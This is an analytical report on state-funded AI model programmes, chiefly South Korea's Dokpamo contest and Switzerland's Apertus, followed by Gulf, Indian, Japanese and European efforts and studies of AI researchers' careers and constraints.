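The company cases leave out teams that failed, and each company started with different resources. South Korea's Independent AI Foundation Model project, which Koreans call Dokpamo, partly avoids both problems. The government supplied several teams with chips and data, scored their models on common tests, and published results for the losing teams as well as the winners.

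The Ministry of Science and ICT announced the project in June 2025. Fifteen consortia applied and the ministry chose five (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026, *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*). Their leaders were the mobile operator SK Telecom; LG AI Research, part of the LG conglomerate; Naver Cloud, part of the company behind Korea's main search engine; NC AI, an offshoot of a games developer; and the start-up Upstage. The ministry planned to drop one team about every six months and support the last two through 2027. It set the teams a target of 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

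### Similar support for unequal teams

| Input | State support | Differences between teams |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, first round | Equivalent of about 3,000 H100s | Shared by three teams, rented from SK Telecom and Naver |
| Chips, first half of 2026 | About 768 B200s per team | Large companies could add their own |
| Shared data | About $45 million | Same collection for all |
| Data the team chose | About $2 million per team | Same budget |
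| Recruits from abroad | About $1.4 million per team | Only Upstage used it |

*LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that support would rise to about 1,000 B200s in the second half of the year. The shared data was mostly Korean books, news articles and broadcasts, with some government records.

The teams' own resources were much less equal. SK Telecom, LG and Naver had all pretrained language models before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and SK Telecom and Naver had enough chips to rent some to the state. Reports on the contest don't include comparable headcounts for the large companies, so the contest can't be used to measure how results vary with the number of engineers.

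The project had a total budget of about $350 million. The government had spent roughly 200 billion won ($150 million) of it by late September 2026, according to *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’* (2026), a report in 헤럴드경제 미주판, the American edition of a Korean business newspaper.

### The first round and the "from scratch" rule

LG won the first round in January 2026 with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, the opinions of ten outside experts for 35, and user tests for 25. Digital Today reported that NC AI missed the minimum benchmark score.

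Naver Cloud passed the benchmarks, but the ministry disqualified it for using trained encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models. Encoders are the networks that turn images and sound into numbers a language model can process. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, the ministry allowed open-source tools, but each team had to train its model itself from newly initialised weights, and no outside licence could restrict the model's use.

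Naver replied that the encoders were separate from its main model and that it could replace them with its own at any time. According to Kan and colleagues, the rules were unclear at first, and the teams had already submitted their models when the ministry decided to allow foreign designs but not foreign weights. Naver accepted the decision and declined to compete again.

Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that what matters is the right to modify and operate a model independently. This is a strong argument for a government worried about losing access, because nobody can remotely switch off an encoder that runs on Korean servers under a permissive licence. The rule is easier to defend as a way of building know-how, since a team that downloads an encoder doesn't learn to train one.

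Upstage faced a more serious accusation. Ko Suk-hyun, who heads the start-up Sionic AI, suggested that Upstage might have adapted a Chinese model, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air, instead of training its own. He compared it with Upstage's Solar Open 100B and found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between their normalisation parameters, which rescale signals inside the network.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional, but unrelated lists can also score highly. If the numbers in both lists vary independently around the same average, the similarity is approximately:

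cos = m²/(m² + s²)

Here m is the average and s is the standard deviation. Normalisation parameters usually start at 1 and often stay positive. Two unrelated lists with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18 would have a similarity of about 97%. A Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting each list's average first.

Upstage ran that test and found no shared pattern, according to KoreaTechDesk. Upstage also held a public session where it showed training logs, saved checkpoints and a loss curve that started high and fell gradually. A model adapted from trained weights would normally start with a much lower loss. The curve is better evidence than Upstage's claim that only 0.0004% of its parameters matched the Chinese model's, because further training would change nearly every parameter. The ministry let Upstage advance after an additional check.

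Critics also said SK Telecom's code for running its model resembled DeepSeek's. SK Telecom replied that this code had no bearing on whether the company had trained the model from scratch. Under the ministry's rule, the origin of the weights mattered more than borrowed code, and SK Telecom also advanced.

### Fourteen people and 768 chips

With two teams gone instead of one, the ministry held a second selection and added Motif Technologies. Motif had split off in February 2025 from Moreh, a Korean company that makes software for AI infrastructure, and released its first pretrained model, with 2.6 billion parameters, that June. In an interview, *엔비디아가 선택한 국산 AI 모티프* (Seo, 2026), Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, said the company has 31 employees, 14 of whom build models, the same number as during the contest.

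Motif produced a preview of its new model about five months after joining. *Motif 3* (2026), the company's technical report, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, of which 13.2 billion are active, trained on 12.5 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, pretraining took about 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, three quarters as much as for Arcee's Trinity Large. That would take 65 days on 768 chips at Arcee's speed per chip, or 37 days at 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip.

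Kan and colleagues estimate the compute cost at about $15 million, including experiments but excluding salaries and data. Using all 768 chips for five months would come to 2.8 million chip-hours, so their estimate is consistent with a price of about $5.40 per chip-hour.

About 70% of the model's pretraining text came from Nvidia's free, public Nemotron collection, and Nvidia's datasets also supplied most of the examples for the first stage of post-training. The model met the Korean rule on weights but relied heavily on an American company's data work. Using such datasets can save a country a lot of time, but its engineers get less practice building a data pipeline.

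Motif's engineers did have to adapt published training methods. They used QK-Clip, Moonshot's remedy for large attention scores, which normally shrinks queries and keys equally. In Motif's design several queries share each key, and repeated clipping shrank the shared keys towards zero in early tests. The engineers gave the keys a smaller share of the correction:

r = 1/(1 + √G)

G is the number of queries that share a key, and r is the exponent for the key's part of the correction. In Motif 3, G is 5, so r is about 0.31. If a score is twice the limit, the method multiplies the keys by 0.5^0.31, or 0.81, and the queries by 0.5^0.69, or 0.62. An equal split would multiply both by 0.71. The part of the calculation that encodes word position follows a slightly different rule.

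The main run also needed repairs. In some early layers, the router occasionally stopped distributing tokens evenly among the experts. The engineers replaced the faulty router's parameters with those of a neighbouring layer that was working well, and the problem didn't return.

Lim attributes the result to a small, energetic team. He says a former employee who moved to another AI developer found that the chips there sat idle by comparison. Lim has an obvious interest in this explanation, but Motif's experience with cluster software may well have helped it use its chips efficiently.

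### The second round

The ministry eliminated Motif in August 2026. It published the full scores nine days later, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. The scores appear in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개* (최, 안 and 서 [Choi, Ahn and Seo], 2026).

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
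| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

User scores decided the outcome. On benchmarks and expert opinion alone, Motif would have come second with 51.7 points, and LG would have been eliminated with 50.1. The users were 49 AI professionals and about 185 members of the public. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said Motif had outstanding technology but did less well on usability and practical application.

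Kan and colleagues call Motif's last place baffling. They object that users knew which company made each model, and that experts scored the models on vague categories, such as future plans and "ecosystem impact", which favour large companies. They also heard that experts feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad. The ministry says that it consulted the teams repeatedly about the evaluation method and that none objected to the final version beforehand. It later rejected Motif's appeal.

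The low user score could mean that Motif tuned its model too closely to benchmarks, that it had too few people to build a good product, or that users preferred famous names. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The distinction matters for a national programme because a technically strong model can still need a larger organisation to make it useful in offices and factories.

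Small differences in benchmark score are also weak evidence of the quality of a team's researchers. LG had the highest benchmark score in January and the lowest in August, though the tests and the set of competitors had changed.

### How far behind the Korean models were

Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index used in August, the best result among the four Korean teams and about 75% of Claude Opus's leading score of 63. Fable 5 scored 62 and GPT-5.6 scored 61. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that meeting the 95% target would have required more than 57.

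Motif put its lag at three to five months, according to 서 (Seo, 2026), in *'독파모' 참여 모티프*. That looks optimistic, because the July preview scored 44, the same as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which was already about three months old and itself behind the leaders. If V4 Pro trailed the leaders by four months, the average lag Epoch AI measured for the best open-weight models early that year, the preview trailed them by about seven.

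Motif's result is still impressive compared with DeepSeek's, because its pretraining took less than a quarter of the compute used for V4 Pro, assuming DeepSeek used at least as many tokens as it had for V3. With similar state support, Motif also beat SK Telecom and LG on benchmarks, although both could add their own resources. Its lead over these larger companies could come from better engineering, better use of free data or closer attention to the tests, since a shortage of chips can't explain their lower scores.

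The gap between all four Korean teams and the leaders is harder to explain. The working estimate for the largest runs of late 2026 is 10^27 FLOP, about 1,000 times Motif 3's pretraining compute, not counting experiments. That difference alone could account for the gap, but inexperience may also have contributed. Motif had been independent for only a year and a half, and its engineers had never trained a model of this size at the company. No Korean team had a frontier-sized cluster, so the contest can't show how much of the gap more chips would close.

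The contest offers some evidence on the risk of failure. All five original teams and Motif produced working models, so a carefully selected team with modest state compute has a reasonable chance of doing the same. But nine of the 15 original applicants never received support, and most of the chosen companies had trained models before, so the result doesn't apply to a government that has to assemble its first team.

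### The frontier programme

The ministry began to doubt the project's scale after Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In an October interview with ZDNet Korea, Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that companies and experts consulted in the two months after the presentation agreed that competition had changed (안 [Ahn], 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것"*). He also said that 1,000 chips per team would not be enough to keep up with frontier models, and that the country had to concentrate its resources.

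The government therefore plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a separate frontier programme from March 2027, taking shares in the company or companies it selects. Private investors would have to match the money, as Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports. The September budget proposal, described by 서 (Seo, 2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*, shows where the ministry thinks the shortage lies:

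| Item | Proposed spending in 2027 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 chips of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation | 3.85 trillion won |
| About 1 trillion tokens of high-quality data | 800 billion won |
| Programme for frontier AI talent | 25 billion won |

The chip budget is 154 times the talent budget, although the chosen companies would also pay researchers from their own funds. The chip budget comes to nearly $290,000 per chip, so it probably also covers servers, networking and other costs. The data budget is about 60 cents per 1,000 tokens, enough to license or process a lot of existing text but far too little to pay specialists to write all the text.

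Suppose each new chip performs 2 × 10^15 useful operations per second, five times the speed assumed earlier for chips in a national cluster. A 10^27 FLOP run on 10,000 such chips would take about 19 months, while a run the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would take less than four days. Ryu calls it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and hopes to come close to the best Chinese models. Pursuing that goal would leave most of the cluster's time free for experiments and reinforcement learning, provided the team knows how to use it.

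Some experts doubt that the country needs both programmes. In an interview for *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University said that companies and public bodies would probably choose a successful frontier model over the contest's models. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out that the original project was also meant to reach the frontier, which has since moved, and called for a clearer goal.

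The ministry has nevertheless kept the contest. It expects to choose the final two teams in mid-February 2027 and give them the fourth round of support it had promised. According to 김 (Kim, 2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*, the total AI budget reported after the National Assembly's session of 2 December was 9.4 trillion won, the same as in the September proposal. This suggests that the frontier programme survived largely intact. In October the ministry aimed to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and choose where to invest as early as February.

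In October it had not settled who would lead the programme, how several companies might work together, or whether foreigners could invest. Teams from outside the contest may apply, including Motif. Nvidia announced in November that it planned to invest in Motif, which is already working on its next model. Lim said the contest left his company a lot of freedom, because the company received chips and only had to release its model openly. The new programme is set up very differently, and he has not decided whether to apply. He will judge whether it would help the company before he does.

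## National programmes in Europe, the Gulf, India and Japan

South Korea gave chips to companies, most of which had trained models before, while Switzerland gave them to universities. EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich built a family of open models called Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. They published their code, data recipes and an account of what went wrong, so outsiders can see in unusual detail what a state-funded team runs short of once it has a large cluster.

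### Enough chips for the model it trained

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens. The *Apertus* paper (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists a core team of 17 and several dozen contributors, most of them at EPFL and ETH Zurich. Training the larger model used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 chips in Alps, the supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

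That model took an estimated 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP to train, twice as much as DeepSeek-V3 and slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, a far stronger model that came out four months later. In a slide presentation, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (2026), Imanol Schlag, one of the project's three leaders, describes Apertus as comparable to Meta's Llama 3 family. In April 2024, Meta had released a Llama 3 model with the same number of parameters and about as many training tokens. A shortage of chips for the final run can't explain why Apertus was so far behind.

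The team did not waste its chips either. Each one processed 723 tokens per second. By the 6ND formula, that is about 3.0 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 31% of peak speed. Hugging Face reached about 30% with a much smaller model.

CSCS's engineers had to work hard for that speed, because Alps had never run such a large job. They traced unpredictable slowdowns in early runs partly to slow storage and partly to a bug in Nvidia's driver that overwhelmed some processor cores. They also patched a fault in the Linux kernel that had been crashing whole machines. Old file caches took up memory that the chips needed for training, so the engineers added a check that at least 90% of that memory was free before a machine could join a job. A country that buys the same chips but has no such centre would need to find people who can do this work.

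### A smooth run with an untested learning rate

The main run had no major loss spikes, which surprised its developers. They rolled it back once after an invalid loss value, probably caused by faulty hardware, and once after an experiment with 8-bit arithmetic. The experiment made training 26% faster, but the loss rose sharply after about 300 billion tokens.

The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, had a less visible problem. Developers usually lower the learning rate near the end of pretraining, which makes the loss fall faster, but doing so made little difference here. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think the peak rate of 10^−5 was too low from the start, and say a tight schedule kept them from working out how the best rate changes with model size.

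The smaller Apertus model had a peak learning rate of 1.1 × 10^−4. The square-root rule from the K2-Horizon models would give the larger one 1.1 × 10^−4/√(70/8), or 3.7 × 10^−5, nearly four times the rate the team chose. The rule comes from different models, so this is only a rough guide. But when the team resumed training in 2026, it compared several learning rates on an old checkpoint and chose double the original.

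New methods made the learning rate harder to choose. Apertus used an optimiser called AdEMAMix and a new activation function, both of which project members had helped to invent. In tests at 3 billion parameters, the full recipe matched a well-tuned standard design with 30–40% fewer training tokens. However, nobody had used AdEMAMix in a model as large as Apertus, so the team had no proven learning rate to copy.

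The Apertus team left out mixture-of-experts designs because it hadn't tested them enough before the run began. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 use this design to get more capability from each operation, so its absence probably explains part of the gap. Extra time for experiments might have helped Apertus more than a longer final run.

### How much the data rules explain

Apertus follows stricter data rules than almost any other large model. The team honoured website owners' opt-outs, including those added after the pages were collected. It removed personal details and toxic text, and used only code with permissive licences. The team also left 2% of the tokens out of the loss calculation to break up passages that the model might otherwise memorise and recite.

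Fan and colleagues' experiments suggest that a general model loses little from the opt-outs, which Schlag says removed only 4% of the non-English data. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Apertus, sees a larger loss. He told Swissinfo that giving up some data affects performance and general capabilities (*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*).

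The rules may matter more in post-training, where licences exclude many useful datasets. Still, Olmo 3.1, an American model with fully public training data and only 32 billion parameters, scored 73.8% on a test of tool use, while the 2026 version of the larger Apertus scored 70.1%. Olmo's rules on opt-outs are looser, but the comparison suggests that publishing all the data doesn't by itself keep a model this far behind.

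### A second version with a different team

Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026. The team continued training the existing models on text, images and sound, with about 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe what went wrong:

| Problem | Cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller model trained without its best English web text, mathematics and code | Files were scattered across personal directories, and the launch scripts found only some | The team discarded the run |
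| The same run had too high a learning rate | Small tests had favoured doubling it | The restart used the old rate |
| Parts of the prepared data vanished | The cluster automatically deletes files in temporary storage | The team could regenerate them |
| Converted models did worse in tests than the originals | The conversion program dropped a setting | Some apparent losses of ability weren't real |
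| The larger model saw only part of its image and audio data | The next Apertus model needed the chips | It was little better than the smaller model at these tasks |

Only the last problem came from a shortage of compute. Poor data management caused the missing and deleted files, and one experienced engineer responsible for the whole collection might have prevented both. Choosing the learning rate took more judgement, since doubling it harmed the smaller model but suited the larger one.

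Only six of the 17 people on the first version's core team were also on the second's, which had 23 members. Another two were contributors, and the remaining nine aren't listed as authors of the second version, although some may have been working on the next model. The project's Apertus team page lists one current research engineer for pretraining and two former ones, one of whom joined Nvidia. Most of the others on the page are students, who leave when they finish their degrees. This turnover is partly intended, because Schlag gives teaching the next generation as one reason for building a national model, but it means the project has to keep training replacements.

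EPFL (2026) has tried to hire more permanent staff by offering engineers pay well above academic scales. Its advertisement, now closed, also promised more than 10 million chip-hours a year for pretraining. At the speed Apertus reached, 10 million hours provide about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the larger Apertus model one and a half times. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 90 years at that rate, so Switzerland could not reach the frontier with this allocation however many people it hired.

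When CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 of Apertus, the Swiss model, Schlag said it was not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models. Its users include the canton of Ticino, which translates confidential documents with it, and a Basel news site, which searches transcripts of the cantonal parliament with it. Swissinfo counts over four million downloads and at least 70 outside deployments. But Liip, a Zurich agency that tested Apertus for answering residents' questions, has not used it in any client project.

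Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus for clients, estimates that its first version was about two years behind the best American models. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, told the Swiss IT company ti&m that he thought fully open models were a few months behind open-weight models, which were a few months behind commercial ones. Magnolfi's estimate fits the test scores better. On a test of finding and combining information in texts of 128,000 tokens, the larger Apertus 1.5 model scored 65.9%, while a 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba scored 94.1%.

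Jaggi said the main challenge was the accelerating pace of the field, and the schedule for Apertus 2.0 supports him. In slides from May 2026, Schlag promised the new version, up to ten times as large as the first, for later that year. By the project's first anniversary, the official roadmap listed it for 2027.

### Abu Dhabi, India and Japan

The United Arab Emirates has dealt with its shortage of experienced people by looking abroad. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon models mainly on RefinedWeb, a collection of filtered web text. The 2023 RefinedWeb paper had nine authors, five of whom worked at LightOn, a company in Paris. The largest Falcon model has 180 billion parameters, and training it on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3 required over a year later. The institute kept the model and the data but lost much of the skill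 behind them. The paper's first author, Guilherme Penedo, moved to Hugging Face, where he led the work on FineWeb, and three of his LightOn colleagues founded their own start-up.

MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university behind the K2-Horizon models, has opened laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris, so it can hire people who don't want to move to the Gulf. Its engineers mostly describe difficulties with loss spikes and training settings, which more chips would not have solved.

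In April 2025, the Indian government chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national model and awarded it 4,096 H100 chips for six months. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, this would be enough for seven training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Sarvam had more trouble finding text than chips. When it released a small model in 2024, it described good data in Indian languages as scarce, and it had generated synthetic text to fill the gap. A month after the award, it released an adaptation of a Mistral model, which drew criticism in India. In February 2026, it presented two models trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

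Japan at first spread its support over many teams. Since 2024 its economy ministry has subsidised computing time through a programme called GENIAC. The National Institute of Informatics used public computing time to train a model with 172 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens. The model was very big for the amount of training it received, at 12 tokens per parameter compared with 214 for the larger Apertus model. In December 2025, Japanese newspapers reported a government plan to put about 1 trillion yen over five years into a new company, with around 100 engineers from SoftBank, the AI developer Preferred Networks and other firms. Unlike the earlier grants, the plan would bring together experienced people as well as chips.

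### Does know-how decay between projects?

In the European Union, people disagree about whether to fund data centres first or the people who build models. Stasenko and Langlais, who run the French developer Pleias, argue for funding the model builders first.

Stasenko and Langlais start from how much model training has changed. Developers now train sparse mixtures of experts in low precision, use reinforcement learning heavily and learn from records of agents at work. A team that trained a conventional model in 2023 and then stopped has little experience with these methods. It also lacks the in-house models that help to train new ones, which somebody has to build even if they aren't good enough to sell. European teams increasingly use Chinese models to help with training, a dependence that Stasenko and Langlais consider dangerous and largely unnoticed.

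By one count, the United States and China each have about ten competitive developers, while Europe has one or none, depending on whether Mistral counts as competitive. Having several developers close together would help because engineers who leave one could take their skills to another, and data companies would have more than one customer. Europe also lacks this kind of data market.

They make an exception for public supercomputers, which they call the one place in Europe where people have built real expertise in large-scale distributed training. They think private data centres have contributed less because Europe has no technology giants to provide the initial demand, and developers often announce large projects and then quietly cancel them.

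Stasenko and Langlais reject the alternative of building only applications, which Bruegel's 2024 brief had described as prospering below the technology frontier. They concede that this was a reasonable position for a region that had already lost the lead, but argue that the suspension of June 2026 exposed its weakness, since a company that builds on a foreign model can lose its product overnight.

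Pleias would gain from public funding for European developers. According to GENCI, the French agency for high-performance computing, Pleias has already used the national supercomputer Jean Zay to develop its 2-trillion-token training collection.

The Swiss experience supports the claim about supercomputers, since CSCS's engineers solved problems that appear only in very large jobs. The history of BLOOM, the open model trained on Jean Zay in 2022, also supports it. At least three of the 18 people listed on Mistral's first paper had worked on BLOOM. They took their skills to a company that could pay for the next model, which suggests that Europe loses know-how through departures as well as through lack of practice.

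The evidence that know-how decays is weaker. Apertus lost most of its first core team. Its second version had some avoidable accidents, but it also corrected a learning rate that was wrong in the first. Written records and a few returning staff evidently preserved some of the lessons.

Slow funding creates a similar problem. ePotentia's *The gaps in Europe's Frontier AI Strategy*, a company blog post based on its experience evaluating EU projects, describes consortia that spend 18 months training a model and find that three free ones have already overtaken it. The company recommends adapting existing models instead, which would deliver better tools sooner but give engineers no practice in pretraining. Helmholtz's *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models* argues instead that public researchers need a complete training pipeline of their own, because most experts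 outside the leading companies can't see how these models are made.

### The case for compute and capital

Many Europeans have shown they can train leading models, though usually for American companies. Meta's Paris laboratory did much of the work on the first Llama. Jakub Pachocki, who studied in Warsaw, led the development of GPT-4 and became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024. These careers support the view that Europe has able people but lacks the means to employ them. They also fit the Pleias view, because the Paris team and Pachocki gained their experience inside companies with large clusters and a steady series of models.

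Only two of the 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by June 2025 were European, both from Mistral, according to an Epoch AI count cited in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief*. Even Apertus was trained with less compute than that.

OpenEuroLLM (2026), a large public consortium building open models for European languages, reports the same shortage. After its first year, Jan Hajič of Charles University praised the partners' expertise and said that securing more compute for the final models remained a significant challenge. This is harder to dismiss than an outside analyst's opinion, because the consortium already had the expertise and was still short of chips. It also qualifies the claim by Stasenko and Langlais that Europe has secured public compute. Europe's public machines serve many scientific users, so a project can be short of chips even when the continent has enough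 for its model. Apertus had the same problem when it had to give up the chips for its larger model early.

*Compute for Good*, a 2024 report, judged that the EuroHPC machines were unlikely to help companies train frontier models, despite total funding of around €7 billion. Bruegel's García-Herrero and Martens called for Europe to close its compute gap. The RAND study by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele attributes the gap to a lack of capital and proposes linking Europe's data centres for joint training runs.

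Some arguments for data centres are more about running models than training them. *Europe 2031*, a widely read scenario, urges heavy investment so that Europe can run advanced models on its own territory. A reply, *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, objects that the case depends on unstated assumptions. The data centres would still need models to run. If American suppliers withheld theirs, Europe would have to use open-weight models or train its own, and training its own would again raise the question of who would do the work.

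### A joint programme of "bridge powers"

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle-sized countries share the cost of developing advanced AI. It was written by 29 researchers and policy specialists and published by an Oxford research initiative. It describes these countries as "bridge powers" that have skilled people, data and some compute, but cannot stay at the frontier alone. Negele worked on both this proposal and the RAND study, so the two are not fully independent.

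Pooling makes sense for compute, because training a model costs the same whether one country or twenty will use it. Abecassis and colleagues project that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, though they warn that such estimates are unreliable. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips of the same type as Alps. At the per-chip speed reached in training Apertus, Jupiter would need over four years for a run of 10^27 FLOP. A planned European "gigafactory" with 100,000 chips could finish the same run in about two months if each chip managed 2 × 10^15 useful operations per second. Under the proposal, five such sites were expected by 2027.

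The case for recruitment is weaker. Abecassis and colleagues say that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and that a joint programme could "call home" many of them. The list comes from Google Scholar profiles labelled "machine learning". Citation counts reflect influential papers, often old ones, and are a poor guide to who can build a large model. The figure also includes anyone born outside those two countries, even if they left decades ago or come from a country that would never join.

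Money might attract some of the right people. Paying 200 of them $5 million each would cost $1 billion a year, less than a sixth of the projected cost of one leading training run in 2028. But governments would find such salaries hard to defend to voters, and Meta's much larger offers did not quickly close its gap with the leading companies. The proposal also relies partly on other attractions, such as responsible development and shared democratic control. Some researchers care about these, but nobody has tested how many would leave a job at a leading company for them.

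Pooling can't turn several inexperienced teams into an experienced one. Ten countries with 10,000 chips each could pool 100,000, but if their teams have only trained models like Apertus, none of them has experience training one 150 times as large. Teams that pooled their work would probably waste less effort, since one group could work out a learning rate or repair a network driver for everyone. Steady funding would also let staff move straight from one model to the next, as Stasenko and Langlais ask.

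These benefits depend on putting people in the same place. Abecassis and colleagues recommend fewer core sites than member states, to create a critical mass of talent, but governments that pay for a joint project usually want part of it in their own country. Meta's experience with Llama 4 suggests that a large organisation working in parallel can do worse than a small team. Members would also have to trust one another with training methods that companies normally keep secret.

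Before ordering any chips, the programme's founders could test its main assumption cheaply by asking a few dozen people who have worked on frontier training runs to sign conditional contracts.

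## Surveys and career records of AI researchers

Before trying to recruit experienced model builders, a government needs some idea of who they are and where they trained. In the most detailed study of such backgrounds, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Their update, published by Stanford University's Hoover Institution (2026), adds the papers on the V3.2 and V4 models.

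### DeepSeek's authors

The researchers used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scientific publications, to trace each author's career through the institutions listed on their papers. Someone who published from Peking University in 2019 and from Stanford in 2022 would count as having moved to the United States.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
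| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

On these figures, China can staff a strong developer largely from its own universities. But the update has no known affiliation for 85 authors. The share who had worked only in China would rise from 53.5% to 65% if all 85 had, and fall to 41% if none had.

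Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, and only ten of them have purely Chinese career records. Experience abroad therefore seems more common in this core team than among the other researchers.

The core also seems very stable. Thirty-one people appeared on all of the first five papers, and anyone on all seven must be one of them. Unless the update's stricter rule for including authors changed the count, the whole core has stayed on the author lists for over two years, although a paper can credit people who have since left. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that every frontier organisation is losing operational understanding because of turnover among technical leaders, which may be too sweeping if DeepSeek is an exception.

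### What publication records miss

Some of the career records look wrong. The 2025 list of American institutions includes a children's hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and a charity for infants. Two members of the core team are listed as having spent time at a Japanese pharmacy university and a drug research company. The study also records Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although he studied in Hangzhou and built his hedge fund there.

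Many Chinese researchers share a name once it is written in Latin letters, so the catalogue can merge several people into one profile and credit an author with someone else's foreign affiliations and citations. It can also miss time spent abroad, because a person who took a master's degree abroad without publishing would count as never having left China.

Zegart and Johnston argue from citation counts that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than press reports suggested. In 2025 the median was 501 citations for DeepSeek's core team, 249 for all DeepSeek authors, and 338 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1 report. The core team consists of DeepSeek's most established researchers, so the median for all DeepSeek authors is the fairer comparison with OpenAI's full list.

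Citations are a poor measure of engineering skill. An engineer who can find a faulty network driver may have none. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff as authors, and they get the same credit for it as the people who kept the training run stable. The rise in the median citation count from 249 to 681 partly reflects the popularity of DeepSeek's own papers, so it doesn't show that the company hired more experienced people. The Economist points out that counting conference papers has a related problem, because America's leading researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories.

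### Asking researchers what limits them

A survey can reach people whose skills don't show up in citations. In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers in the United States about compute, data and talent. CSET drew up a list of about 27,000 researchers who had published in leading journals and conferences and 3,900 people in industry (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024, *Resource Democratization*). It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, from less than 2% of the people on the list. Two thirds of those who finished the survey worked in academia.

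| Question | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to your most significant recent project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First priority if your project's budget doubled | 52% | About a fifth | About a fifth |

The budget question comes closer to identifying a binding constraint, because it is about what people would do with extra money. The question about importance is less useful because almost any successful project needs "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" (the survey's wording), while plenty of good research needs little compute.

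Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Yet when they chose which kinds of government help would be useful, 268 picked compute and 148 picked technical staff. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people prefer help they can use flexibly and may not want staff they haven't vetted.

CSET published its own report on the survey in 2023 and concluded that talent is in some ways more important than compute for AI research. It also found that heavy users of compute were more worried about getting enough of it and more often made it their top budget priority. Most of the heaviest users were still far from the frontier. The top group started at about 50,000 chip-hours, so the main training run of a model as small as SmolLM3 would have been enough to qualify.

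The survey also predates ChatGPT. Musser, the CSET report's lead author, wrote in an opinion article that policy should suit the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models". A government that wants to train such a model should therefore be careful about applying the survey's averages.

Academic researchers may have felt less need for chips because many useful ideas can first be developed with only a few. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half came from work that used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Testing whether such an idea still helps in a large model takes far more chips. Scher adds that the extent to which compute limits frontier research is not publicly established.

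*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at a frontier company. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. One scientist at a frontier company called human time a key constraint on current progress.

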